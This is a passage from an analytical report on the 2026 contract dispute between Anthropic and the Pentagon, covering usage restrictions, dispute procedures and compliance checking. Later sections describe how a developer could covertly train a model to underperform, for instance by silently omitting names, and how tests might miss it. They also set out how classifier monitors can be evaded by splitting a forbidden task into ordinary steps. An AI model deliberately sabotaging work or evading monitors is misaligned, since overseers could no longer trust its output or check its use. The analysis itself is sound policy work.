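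It is less clear whether the contract allowed the use. Fortune (2026) reported on 21 February that Anthropic had also banned "lethal" or "kinetic" applications, and that any direct role for Claude in the gunfire would probably have broken the company's terms. Michael wrote in his March memorandum that the terms "clearly permitted" the use. But he also told Pirate Wires that planning a kinetic strike with Claude would violate the terms, and the raid included such strikes. Both statements can be true if Claude did something else, such as analysing foreign intelligence, which Anthropic's policy allowed. If Claude helped to plan the strikes, Anthropic may have had a contractual reason to ask.

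The court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model running on Pentagon systems, so Michael's fear that the company could switch off the software during an operation was unfounded. But Anthropic could have refused to renew its contracts or to supply the next model, and in February Claude was the only large language model authorised on the Pentagon's classified networks. An official who heard that Anthropic was asking questions about a raid therefore had good reason to look for a second supplier.

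### The ultimatum of 24 February

Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth in Washington on 24 February. According to Heck's account, which the district court summarises and the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over the department.

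He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and prevent it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require companies to prioritise defence orders.

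The court saw a contradiction between the two threats, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. The Pentagon could reply that an organisation may depend on a supplier it does not trust. In the August interview that CDR Salamander transcribed, Michael said that the department was "single-threaded" on one vendor at the time and that Hegseth needed time to bring in others. The threats also worked well together as negotiating tactics, because the designation would make a refusal expensive and the Defense Production Act could make it pointless. But the Pentagon's later argument that Claude itself was too dangerous to use is hard to reconcile with the fact that Hegseth was considering forcing Anthropic to supply it.

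Anthropic's lawyers say Amodei told the Pentagon he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed an operation. Michael's examples of the drone swarm and the hypersonic missile do not contradict this, because they were hypothetical. He was objecting to what the terms might prevent in the future.

### The wording in the last three days

The two sides exchanged several drafts before the deadline. The Pentagon said publicly that it had agreed in principle to both of Anthropic's restrictions. But Amodei said in an interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, that one Pentagon draft seemed to meet Anthropic's terms but added qualifiers such as "if the Pentagon deems it" appropriate. According to Dellinger, Amodei wrote to Michael on 26 February that the proposed language appeared to "completely remove our redlines".

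Both descriptions could fit the same draft. Suppose the draft said that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans unless the Pentagon deemed it appropriate. A spokesman could truthfully say that the draft contained the restriction. But the Pentagon could have lifted the restriction without asking anyone, so it would not have prevented any use the Pentagon wanted.

Amodei refused publicly on the same day, saying in a statement that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand. The company also said that the new wording had "made virtually no progress" on either limit, as Fortune (2026) reported, but that it was not walking away from the negotiations. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*, reported its complaint that the compromise came with "legalese" that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards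 at will. Michael called Amodei a liar with a "God complex" at the time, according to Fortune (2026). He said in August that Anthropic had announced on the day of the refusal that it was pulling out, which does not match the company's statement or its later emails.

One dispute was over a phrase about the bulk acquisition and analysis of data. Amodei told his staff in an internal memo that the Pentagon had proposed removing it from the contract near the end of the talks. The memo leaked, and the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive summarised it. Amodei wrote it just after the talks had broken down, so it is a partisan account, but it fits what each side said elsewhere. He had repeatedly described the purchase and analysis of Americans' data as the use he feared. Michael told Pirate Wires that the Pentagon uses commercial data to adjust its AI systems and build better intelligence profiles.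 He found it "nuts" that a company that buys databases and scrapes the internet would object when the Pentagon did the same.

Michael's complaint shows how a broad phrase could have blocked useful work. Suppose one office buys phone-location records to predict how crowds leave a stadium, and another uses the same records to list everyone who attended a protest. Both acquire and analyse data in bulk, so a broad phrase could have blocked both. A clause against building profiles of individual Americans would have stopped only the second. The Pentagon was evidently open to some wording on the subject, since it accepted OpenAI's March amendment on commercially acquired data.

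### The orders of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude even for work unrelated to defence, such as answering emails from civilian customers. Hegseth also said that Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months, so he expected the military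 to keep using the model while it found a replacement.

Trump wrote that the decision about how the military fights belongs to the commander-in-chief. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Neither man mentioned surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Civilian agencies that had not been part of the argument over GenAI.mil began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its AI service for federal agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, blocked access to Claude. On 28 February the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model.

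After the announcement, Michael completed his four-page memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a war, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

### "Very close"

On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei again. He thanked Amodei for sending his latest draft quickly and, after reviewing it with the Pentagon's lawyers, wrote, "I think we are very close here". He appears to have attached updated contract language, and he added that he was running out of time. Anthropic received notice of the designation later that day.

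The district court found it difficult to reconcile this email with a memorandum, completed two days earlier, that called the company an "unacceptable" threat. Michael may have wanted to reach a deal before the Pentagon delivered the designation that Hegseth had already signed, which would fit his remark about running out of time. But that would mean he thought a suitable contract could remove the danger, which is hard to believe if he expected the company to sabotage weapons.

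News of Amodei's memo to his staff also broke on 4 March. He had written it on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon cut ties. He called OpenAI's technical safeguards "safety theater" and said that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. Semafor reported that the leak infuriated the administration and encouraged officials to carry out the designation. But Hegseth had signed the designation on 3 March, and the court found nothing to suggest that officials knew of the memo by then. The leak could still explain why the Pentagon delivered the notice on 4 March instead of finishing the contract, though nobody has shown that it did.

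The next day, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that negotiations had resumed. Amodei wrote of "productive conversations" over the previous several days about keeping the two exceptions or, failing that, arranging a smooth transition. Michael then announced that there was no active negotiation, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic went to court on 9 March.

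### Meaning, authority and trust

The two sides disagreed partly about the meaning of words, and they made progress on that part. By Michael's own account, Anthropic accepted his drone-swarm example and agreed that orbital interceptors would need automation. The grey area that the administration official described to Axios was real, and the phrase about bulk data was ambiguous. Negotiators can narrow such ambiguities with definitions and examples, but three months is not a long time to do that for a new technology.

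The disagreement about authority was harder to resolve through contract wording. Michael argued that the government, not individual companies, should have the final say over how the military uses AI, a person familiar with the talks told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A clearer ban would not have met that objection and might have strengthened it, because it would have left the Pentagon less room to decide for itself.

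In his August interview, Michael said Anthropic should not tell the Pentagon how to use a model, just as Boeing does not tell it where it can fly a plane. The comparison fits Anthropic's surveillance ban, which concerns what the customer does with a working product. It fits autonomous weapons less well, because Amodei presented his objection to them as a limit on what the product can safely do, and aircraft makers do tell customers how fast a plane can safely fly and how much it can carry. But an aircraft maker normally warns a military customer about the danger and leaves the decision to its commanders, whereas Anthropic wanted a binding promise.

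Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose its suppliers. He claimed only the right to refuse to sell on certain terms. The Pentagon's best reply is that refusing to sell has much the same effect as a veto when no other company can do the work. That argument was serious in early February, when Claude was the only frontier model on the classified networks. It weakened on 27 February, when OpenAI signed its own agreement covering those networks.

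Distrust made a compromise on authority less likely. A company that trusted the Pentagon's judgment might have tolerated a clause letting the Pentagon decide what was appropriate. Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic was leaking the talks to recruit OpenAI's researchers and win over consumers who disliked Trump. Anonymous administration officials were briefing reporters too, and Amodei complained about it in his emails. Dellinger points out that Michael held stock in xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. This is a possible conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that the stock affected how he negotiated.

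Distrust also best explains why the Pentagon went beyond ending the contract. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the dispute had begun as "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation". He thought the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law and, as he saw it, on an approval role, and grew further when the company criticised the Pentagon in the press and asked about the Maduro operation. The last two complaints concern Anthropic's behaviour and would have remained even if the lawyers had agreed on every clause. By August, according to the district court, trust was the only factor specific to Anthropic that the government still relied on.

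The email of 4 March makes it harder to say whether the talks ended over authority or distrust. The court describes the email without quoting the attached draft, so it is unclear which side had changed its position. If the Pentagon had accepted both limits without its qualifiers, the dispute over authority was nearly settled, and distrust is the more likely reason that no contract followed. If instead Anthropic had accepted the qualifiers, it was about to give up the position that had led Hegseth to denounce the company five days earlier.

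## Who decides what a disputed term means?

Even if Michael and Amodei had signed a contract in March 2026, they would probably have eventually disagreed about whether it allowed a particular use. American procurement law has a standard procedure for such disagreements, but it works best for disputes about money and may not cover the Pentagon's AI agreements.

### The ordinary procedure

Suppose a developer sells its model directly to the Pentagon under an ordinary procurement contract that forbids lethal autonomous warfare, then learns of a use it believes breaks the ban. Under the Contract Disputes Act of 1978, the developer starts by sending a written claim to the contracting officer, the official who signs and manages the contract for the government. The claim can ask for money or only for a ruling on what a term means. The officer usually has 60 days to decide the claim or set a later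 date for deciding it. If no decision arrives in time, the developer can treat the claim as denied.

An employee of the customer therefore decides first. The developer can then appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or, within 12 months, to the US Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government. Appeals about Pentagon contracts go to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Forum You Chose Yesterday May Control the Claim You File Tomorrow* (2026). The law requires the board's judges, but not the court's, to be experts in government contracts, and the board must keep its proceedings as informal, quick and inexpensive as it can. Neither the board nor the court has to defer to the contracting officer.

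While a dispute is pending, the developer usually has to keep supplying the model. Tillipman explains that a contractor typically performs first and seeks relief later, usually in the form of money. A developer that stopped supplying the Pentagon in protest would risk termination for default. It might argue that the duty to continue covers disagreements within the contract but not a use that the contract forbids altogether. Some versions of the standard clause leave room for that argument, but the developer would learn whether it was right only after stopping work.

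A developer might prefer a federal district court, which can order an agency to stop doing something. Daily Journal's *United Aeronautical Corp. v. United States Air Force* summarises an appeals court ruling that a contractor could not sue there because its claim fell under the Contract Disputes Act. The Court of Federal Claims is a poor substitute because, as Lawfare noted when writing about government funding cut-offs, suing there does not readily allow preliminary injunctions, which stop conduct while a case continues. Anthropic could sue in a district court in March because it relied on the Constitution and other laws to challenge its exclusion and did not ask the judge to interpret its contract.

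The procedure also requires the developer to have a contract with the government. When the Pentagon used Claude through a prime contractor, Anthropic could only complain to the contractor or ask it to bring a claim in the contractor's own name. A contractor hoping for more Pentagon work might be reluctant to do that. The Pentagon had not signed the terms covering Claude, but Michael wrote in his March memorandum that they "clearly permitted" the disputed use.

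### Disputes under other transaction agreements

The July 2025 awards to the four developers were other transaction agreements. Tillipman points out that, according to the Pentagon's guide, the Contract Disputes Act does not cover these agreements. The parties can copy the Act's dispute procedure, write their own or include none. Under DARPA's model agreement, for example, the two sides first discuss the dispute. If they can't resolve it, it goes to the agency's director, whose decision is final as far as the law allows.

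It is unclear what the four developers agreed to. The Intercept's reporting on the released papers describes no disputes clause, but it quotes only a small part of more than 400 pages. The government blacked out a "System Oversight" section that appears only in OpenAI's February amendment, and the Google and xAI papers released so far have no equivalent. The section might explain who reviews a contested use, but its title could equally refer to routine monitoring.

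If the agreement has no useful clause, the developer can try the Court of Federal Claims. An other transaction agreement can count as a contract there, according to Morrison Foerster's *Court of Federal Claims Asserts Jurisdiction Over OTA Claim*, but only if both sides intended to make a contract, each gives something of value, and the government's representative had authority to bind it. In August 2025 the court heard such a case, *Spectre Corp. v. United States*, much like any other contract dispute and rejected the company's claim for damages, as Morrison Foerster's *Other Transactions vs Procurement Contracts* (2025) describes.

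The legal position is still uncertain for a developer that mainly wants the government to stop the disputed use. McDowell's *Within the Orbit of the Court of Federal Claims* calls disputes over the performance of these agreements a "jurisdictional black hole" and proposes requiring a clause that entitles the injured party to money. A ban on autonomous warfare doesn't specify a payment for violations, so a developer without such a clause could struggle to show that the court has anything to award.

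A company that wins in court might still recover little, as an earlier case suggests. The German company Bitmanagement supplied 3D graphics software to the US Navy through a reseller, and the Navy copied it onto hundreds of thousands of computers. In 2021 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that the parties' conduct had given the Navy an implied licence, on condition that it used tracking software to limit how many people ran the program at once, which it had not done. The Court of Federal Claims set the compensation at $154,400 in 2022, six years after the company sued. Anthropic's harm would be harder to measure, because Bitmanagement's software had a price per user, while Anthropic has never sold a licence for autonomous warfare and would mostly be claiming damage to its reputation.

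### Reading "lethal autonomous warfare"

Courts and boards have well-established rules for interpreting unclear terms. Suppose, for example, that Anthropic's policy forbade "lethal autonomous warfare" without defining it, and a prime contractor accepted the policy. Claude then sends targets to weapons that strike after 86 seconds unless an officer vetoes the attack. Anthropic says this breaks the ban, while the contractor says a person is supervising every strike.

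A tribunal starts with the ordinary meaning of the words in the context of the whole document, unless the parties evidently intended a technical one. In ordinary English, a weapon that fires unless someone stops it is acting by itself. Directive 3000.09 also counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, and Anthropic could argue that a defence contractor would naturally use the word that way. The prime contractor could cite the Congressional Research Service, which equates autonomy in the directive with a human "out of the loop" and contrasts it with supervised weapons. The contractor could add that the directive defines a weapon system, whereas Anthropic banned a kind of warfare. Anthropic has the stronger argument, because the directive's own text should count for more than a summary of it.

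Tribunals also give great weight to how the parties behaved before the dispute. If the prime had asked in 2025 whether a veto was enough and Anthropic had said yes, that exchange would probably settle the case. Silence can also count as acceptance. The prime could cite a statement, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations". But Anthropic had no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude, and a company can't accept a practice it doesn't know about. Amodei's assurance that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the Maduro operation is better evidence of acceptance, but only of whatever Claude did in that operation.

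The emails between Amodei and Michael would carry less weight, because they concerned a proposed new contract and were written after the dispute began. The prime contractor would still quote Amodei's public description of the forbidden weapons as those that take humans out of the loop "entirely".

Large contracts contain many documents, so they often include an order-of-precedence clause that determines which one prevails in a conflict. The clause long used in federal commercial purchases ranks software licences below the description of what the agency is buying, so a ban in the licence could lose to a broader permission elsewhere in the contract. Which terms apply also depends on how the government buys the product. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), Tillipman explains that a commercial purchase starts from the vendor's standard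 terms. An agency that orders from a master contract negotiated by the General Services Administration inherits that contract's terms and generally cannot override them.

But an order-of-precedence clause ranks only the documents within one contract. Suppose the prime contractor promised the Pentagon that it could use Claude for any lawful purpose, and promised Anthropic that nobody would use Claude for autonomous warfare. Neither promise cancels the other, so if the Pentagon insisted on using Claude for autonomous warfare where that was lawful, the contractor would have to break one of them. The Pentagon could be within its rights and the contractor could still owe Anthropic damages.

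If two reasonable readings still remain, the tribunal can choose the one less favourable to whoever wrote the words. In procurement this rule usually hurts the government, which drafts most of its contracts. Here Anthropic drafted the policy, so the prime contractor would benefit. Courts use the rule as a last resort and give it less force when both sides had lawyers and bargained over the text. The policy that the Pentagon's platform partners accepted had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. If the partners negotiated those changes, Anthropic could argue that both sides wrote the policy.

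A company bidding for a government contract must also ask about any obvious gap or contradiction before it signs, or it cannot later insist on the reading that suits it. The rule stops bidders from spotting a mistake, keeping quiet and charging for it afterwards. A court hearing a commercial dispute between Anthropic and a prime contractor might not apply that rule directly, but general contract law has a similar one: a party that had reason to know how the other side understood a term may have to accept that understanding. The defence industry has argued about the meaning of "autonomous" for years, so a prime contractor that did not ask is in a weak position. But Anthropic also knew about the argument and could have defined the term.

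On these facts, Anthropic should win if the tribunal finds the phrase clear enough to apply. If the tribunal finds it ambiguous, the prime contractor has the advantage because Anthropic wrote the phrase. A sentence stating whether a human veto is enough would have removed most of that risk.

Contract law encourages companies to ask questions early, but the Pentagon treated Anthropic's reported question about the Maduro operation as a sign of hostility. The district court wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary whenever it "asks probing questions". The federal appeals court in Washington took the Pentagon's concern more seriously. Its September opinion said the disagreement over the prohibitions left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". Anthropic had no technical means to stop the Pentagon from using Claude as it intended, but an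 officer planning an operation has reason to avoid a tool whose permitted uses are in dispute.

### Leaving it to government lawyers

A tribunal would rule on a disputed term months or years after the event. Until then, someone has to decide whether the use goes ahead, and the contract can influence who decides.

Under a lawful-use clause, the government's lawyers decide. A military lawyer may advise the commander, and harder questions can go to the Pentagon's general counsel or to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch and often stay secret. Tillipman calls the government "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". OpenAI and the Pentagon may agree today on what the Fourth Amendment requires, she writes, but their agreement lasts only until the government changes its interpretation. In *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic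 is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz inferred from OpenAI's public statements that the company considers anything beyond its red lines already illegal and does not think it should make that legal judgment itself.

These lawyers are well placed to decide because they have security clearances, know the details of the operation and can answer a commander within minutes. They also answer to elected officials, unlike a company's staff. But they may adopt a broad reading of the terms that nobody outside government can challenge. In 2006 the government persuaded a secret surveillance court that a law on business records allowed the National Security Agency to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The public learned of the programme in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it. Under a lawful-use clause, an AI developer could have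 helped to analyse those records for nine years with no contractual ground to object, because the government and the surveillance court both considered the programme lawful.

### Letting the developer suspend service

If a contract lets the developer suspend service when it believes a customer has broken the terms, the developer's interpretation prevails until a tribunal overrules it. Anthropic reserves this right with ordinary customers, but it could not shut down the models running on the Pentagon's systems.

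OpenAI may have more power in practice. If it has "full discretion" over its filters, its staff decide what happens when a filter blocks a request, whatever the contract says about lawful use. Writing in Washington Technology, Tillipman finds it ironic that the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits as a private constraint on the military and then accepted an arrangement that appears to give OpenAI considerable operational control. The unpublished terms may still let the Pentagon override the filters.

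OpenAI has not disclosed how much notice it must give before terminating the agreement over a breach, or whether the Pentagon would first have a chance to correct the breach. Termination would end every use of the model, including harmless ones, and would come only after the forbidden use had happened. The government might also keep using the model after termination. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

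Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case, sets out the main objection to this design. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) says that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the Pentagon faces serious operational uncertainty if a supplier of essential AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". A commander who relies on a model cannot know how the supplier's staff will interpret "autonomous" if they learn what the model is doing.

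The objection is weaker now that the Pentagon has several suppliers. A suspension by one of them would still disrupt work, because staff would have to switch to a model they had not tested for the task.

### Joint panels and outside arbitrators

No known contract for a frontier model gives the decision to a joint body or an independent person, though both arrangements exist elsewhere.

A joint panel could consist of developer and Pentagon staff with security clearances. OpenAI already has cleared employees working on its deployment. They do not appear to have a vote, since Tillipman reports that Altman told his staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

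A panel with equal numbers from each side needs a rule for ties. If the Pentagon wins ties, as DARPA effectively does under its model agreement, the government still decides but must hear the developer's objection first. If a tie blocks the use, the developer has a veto. The parties could apply different rules at different times. For example, the panel might review a new targeting tool before it is deployed, and a tie would block it. Once a base was under attack, the commander would decide alone, and the panel would review the decision within a week. Michael's account of having to telephone Anthropic for exceptions describes the opposite arrangement, in which the discussion takes place during the emergency.

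An independent person could break ties or decide alone. The parties to some large construction projects appoint a board of three outside experts at the start, who follow the work and give quick opinions on disputes so that the builders don't have to wait for a court. Federal law lets agencies agree to binding arbitration under certain conditions, and a retired judge with a security clearance could rule on disputes over an AI contract. After a few cases, both sides would have a set of rulings on words such as "autonomous" and "surveillance".

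The Pentagon would probably object that an arbitrator is no more accountable to voters than a technology executive. The contract could partly answer this objection by limiting the arbitrator to interpreting terms and controlling future uses, with no power to stop an operation under way. Even an independent arbitrator would need to hear from the developer as well as the government. The judges who approved the phone-records programme were independent, but they heard only the government's side. To present its case, the developer would need staff who were allowed to see the evidence.

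### Clauses that deny a veto

Google reportedly accepted a clause on this question that gives it no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. The Information obtained the wording, and The Jerusalem Post repeated it from a Reuters report, but Reuters could not confirm it. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reported the same clause alongside a statement in which Google emphasised work such as logistics, translation and fleet maintenance.

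This could conflict with the clause, also quoted by eWeek, saying that Gemini "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Suppose the Pentagon plans to let Gemini choose targets while an officer glances at the list once an hour, and Google considers that oversight inadequate. The Pentagon could say that choosing software for a mission is an operational decision, so Google must accept it. Google could reply that limiting Gemini's use does not control the mission, because the Pentagon is free to carry it out with another tool.

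Google could also argue that a claim for damages afterwards is not a veto, because it does not stop the Pentagon from acting. This seems the most sensible reading, since it gives both clauses some effect. The Pentagon can act on its own interpretation, and Google can seek compensation if that interpretation was wrong. Google would still have to show that "should not" creates an obligation. The word "lawful" helps Google slightly, because the clause does not protect unlawful decisions, but government lawyers would make the first judgment about which decisions are unlawful.

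A no-veto clause can be compatible with a firm ban. Amodei accepted in February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, so Anthropic could perhaps have signed such a clause and kept its two prohibitions. Hegseth would probably have refused that arrangement, since he described the prohibitions themselves as an attempt to seize "veto power". Neither OpenAI's published extracts nor the reports of xAI's terms contain a comparable clause.

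### Secrecy and speed

All these procedures depend on the developer learning about the disputed use, which is often unlikely on classified networks. Even a developer that finds out may be unable to prove its case. The government can ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, and it has done so in contract disputes. In 1991 the Navy cancelled a stealth aircraft, the A-12, and blamed its builders for the delays. The builders replied that the government had withheld technical knowledge they needed. The Supreme Court ruled in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011) that when secrecy prevents a court from judging such a defence, the court should leave the parties where they stood before the lawsuit. The parties did not settle until 2014.

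A developer in that position would keep whatever the Pentagon had paid, and the Pentagon would continue using the model as it wished. Judges can examine some classified evidence in private, so secrecy doesn't defeat every claim, but the developer cannot count on such a review when it signs the contract.

Secrecy also limits Congress, because legislators cannot judge whether the Pentagon is reading a contract term fairly if they have not seen it. When Warren asked Hegseth for the contract texts in July, she also asked whether they allowed "incidental, non-targeted surveillance".

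Courts are also reluctant to intervene during a war. In April three appeals judges refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion while they considered the case, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during an active conflict. Their order concerned the choice of a supplier. A developer asking a judge to stop one use of its model during a campaign would face at least as much resistance. That resistance would be partly justified, because a mistaken order could get soldiers killed.

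The court agreed to hear Anthropic's case quickly, but the decision still came 200 days after filing. At that pace, a ruling in a contract dispute over the 1,000 targets hit on the first day of the Iran war would have come more than six months after the strikes.

### Is a contract the right instrument?

Tillipman sees these problems as evidence that the government is using procurement for a job it was never designed to do. She writes that contracts bind only the parties that sign them and lack the public debate and permanence of a statute. OpenAI's surveillance terms changed within days because of a public backlash, and Altman announced the changes on social media. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to answer questions about domestic surveillance and lethal targeting. An expert comment published by the University of Oxford similarly argues that contracts cannot replace "governance frameworks"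 able to keep up with AI in warfare.

Tillipman still thinks usage restrictions can be legitimate. In Washington Technology, she writes that contractors restrict the government's use of their products "all the time", and that people who treat this as a new question misunderstand procurement law. This is compatible with her other position, because a contract can legitimately set a limit but be a poor way to settle an urgent argument about it.

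In TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), industry groups argued that the government may not use national security as a pretext in "disagreements over commercial contract terms", and that bypassing established procedures destabilises government contracting. The appeals court's majority also saw the dispute as contractual, but wrote that the First Amendment did not require the Pentagon to continue a relationship it considered a security risk (the passage is reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

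A statute would also need interpretation, and government lawyers would usually be the first to interpret it too. The people under surveillance might never find out, and if they sued, they would have to prove that the programme had affected them. A developer with a contract can object without proving that it was under surveillance, because the government broke a promise to the company itself. However, it must first learn of the breach and be willing to risk its relationship with a very large customer.

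## Can a developer tell whether its terms are being kept?

Anthropic could not have learned of a breach from its own systems, because it cannot read the prompts that officers type into Claude Gov. It also cannot alter or switch off an installed model. For these facts, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California mainly cites a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Ramasamy had an interest in the case, but the government offered no evidence against these facts, and its lawyers relied on his description of how the Pentagon tests new models.

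The risk-scoring software on Claude Gov is the closest thing to a way of checking whether the terms are being kept, although Anthropic cannot see the scores. If an analyst asked the model to rank protesters by their hostility to the president, the software might give the request a high score. A contract could let an auditor with a security clearance read the scores without showing Anthropic any prompts. The auditor would then know which requests to investigate, though a high score alone would not prove a breach.

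Without such an arrangement, Anthropic depends on what others tell it. The Pentagon sends the company feedback and requests about its models, partners such as Palantir may mention a problem, and newspapers sometimes report how the military has used Claude.

### Retraining the next version

The Pentagon worried that Anthropic had too much control over Claude. In a declaration of 17 March, Emil Michael said the company was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he did not repeat that claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. The government's lawyers eventually said that live access to the model was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They feared that Anthropic might secretly change a model's behaviour before delivering it. The California court found no basis for suspecting sabotage, but a federal appeals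 court held in September that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" such manipulation (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The fear makes technical sense. Anthropic updates Claude by training a new model, which the Pentagon installs in place of the old one. Training shapes how the model responds to each kind of request, and nobody can reliably read those tendencies from the billions of numbers that make up the finished model. A developer that objected to mass surveillance could train the next version to refuse such work. It could also train the model to do the work badly without telling the user, for instance by leaving names off a list, which would be far more dangerous for the Pentagon than a refusal.

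Tests are much better at catching refusals than hidden flaws. Before a new version of Claude enters service, cloud providers and the Pentagon check its security, give it prompts that resemble real work, and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Testers would immediately notice if a model refused to analyse radar images, but they might miss one that dropped one name in fifty, and only from lists of Americans, if they never tried such a list.

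The same risk exists with any company that trains its own models, which is a reason to test all such models thoroughly. The Pentagon also has some protection because of how it installs Claude. An installed model does not change, although Michael's March memorandum warned that the model could "drift" and get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. If the Pentagon distrusts a new version, it can keep using the old one while it investigates.

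Training is also Anthropic's only technical means of upholding its terms on Pentagon systems. If the company openly trained Claude Gov to refuse to rank protesters, the model would refuse even with nobody at Anthropic watching. The Pentagon would know about the limit and could decline to install that version. But the model would sometimes refuse legitimate work that looked similar, such as ranking foreign militants by threat. Anthropic also wouldn't know that anyone had asked, because it can see neither the model's refusals nor its answers.

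### What OpenAI's filters and engineers could detect

OpenAI says on its web page that running the model only in the cloud, behind classifiers that it controls, "will enable us to independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It does not say there whether it stores the prompts, who may read an alert, or what happens after one.

A classifier works best when the purpose of a request is clear from its content. It would probably catch an analyst who asked for a loyalty score for every voter in Ohio. It might also detect a weapon that sent images to the model and received targets in return, because the requests would arrive every few seconds in the same format, with no sign of a person typing.

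It would have far more trouble with a forbidden project divided into ordinary tasks. To list everyone who attended a protest, an analyst could ask the model, in four separate requests, for code that matches two tables by phone number, removes duplicates, selects the phones that were within 300 metres of a certain point on a certain afternoon, and adds names and addresses. Programmers ask for such things every day, and the same code could help a city plan its bus routes. If the analyst ran the code on another computer, OpenAI would never see the data.

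A more complex filter could check all of an account's requests from that week and detect how the steps fit together. It would still miss the project if four analysts each did one step, or if one of them used Gemini. The analysts might not be trying to hide anything from OpenAI, because offices that handle secrets often divide work so that few people know its whole purpose.

False alarms would be another difficulty. Suppose the Pentagon sends a million requests a day, 100 of which are forbidden. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would produce 99 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. If each alert takes five minutes to review, checking them would take more than 100 people working eight hours a day. OpenAI could make the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more real violations. If the classifier blocked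 every flagged request automatically, it would interrupt legitimate military work about 10,000 times a day.

Some of OpenAI's contract terms also depend on facts that do not appear in any prompt. For instance, a classifier cannot tell whether a person controls a weapon if an officer approves or rejects the model's suggestions in a different program. OpenAI's surveillance clause applies only if the Pentagon "intentionally" uses the system for that purpose. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept that this word was "the get out of jail free card". A classifier might detect that the model profiled an American, but not whether the analyst intended it to.

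Restrictions on who may use a model are easier to check. The Pentagon reportedly promised to keep its intelligence agencies off the service, and OpenAI could verify this by looking at which organisations have accounts. However, a permitted user could run a request for an agency and pass on the answer. Brad Carson, the former Army general counsel, told The Intercept that he did not believe the contract contained this provision. Carson co-founded a political group that receives some funding from Anthropic, but OpenAI could refute him by publishing the clause.

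OpenAI's cleared engineers could detect some things that a classifier can't. An engineer who helps connect the model to a targeting system would know whether the design requires an officer to approve each target or only allows a veto. But according to The Intercept, their job under the February amendment is to help government staff install and use the system, so they are not there as inspectors. Their clearances do not give them access to every secret programme, and an engineer who did see a breach might not be allowed to describe it to the executives who decide whether to end the contract.

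Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in his leaked memo, which is unfair if they work as described. A filter that blocks only obvious violations still does more than a risk score the developer cannot read. But OpenAI's claim that it can "independently verify" compliance is too strong, since the filter would miss many violations and the engineers would see only part of the work.

The blacked-out "System Oversight" section of the February amendment might cover stored prompts, access to alerts and investigations. Until someone publishes it, the public has only OpenAI's description of how the checks work.

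### "Minimal refusal rates"

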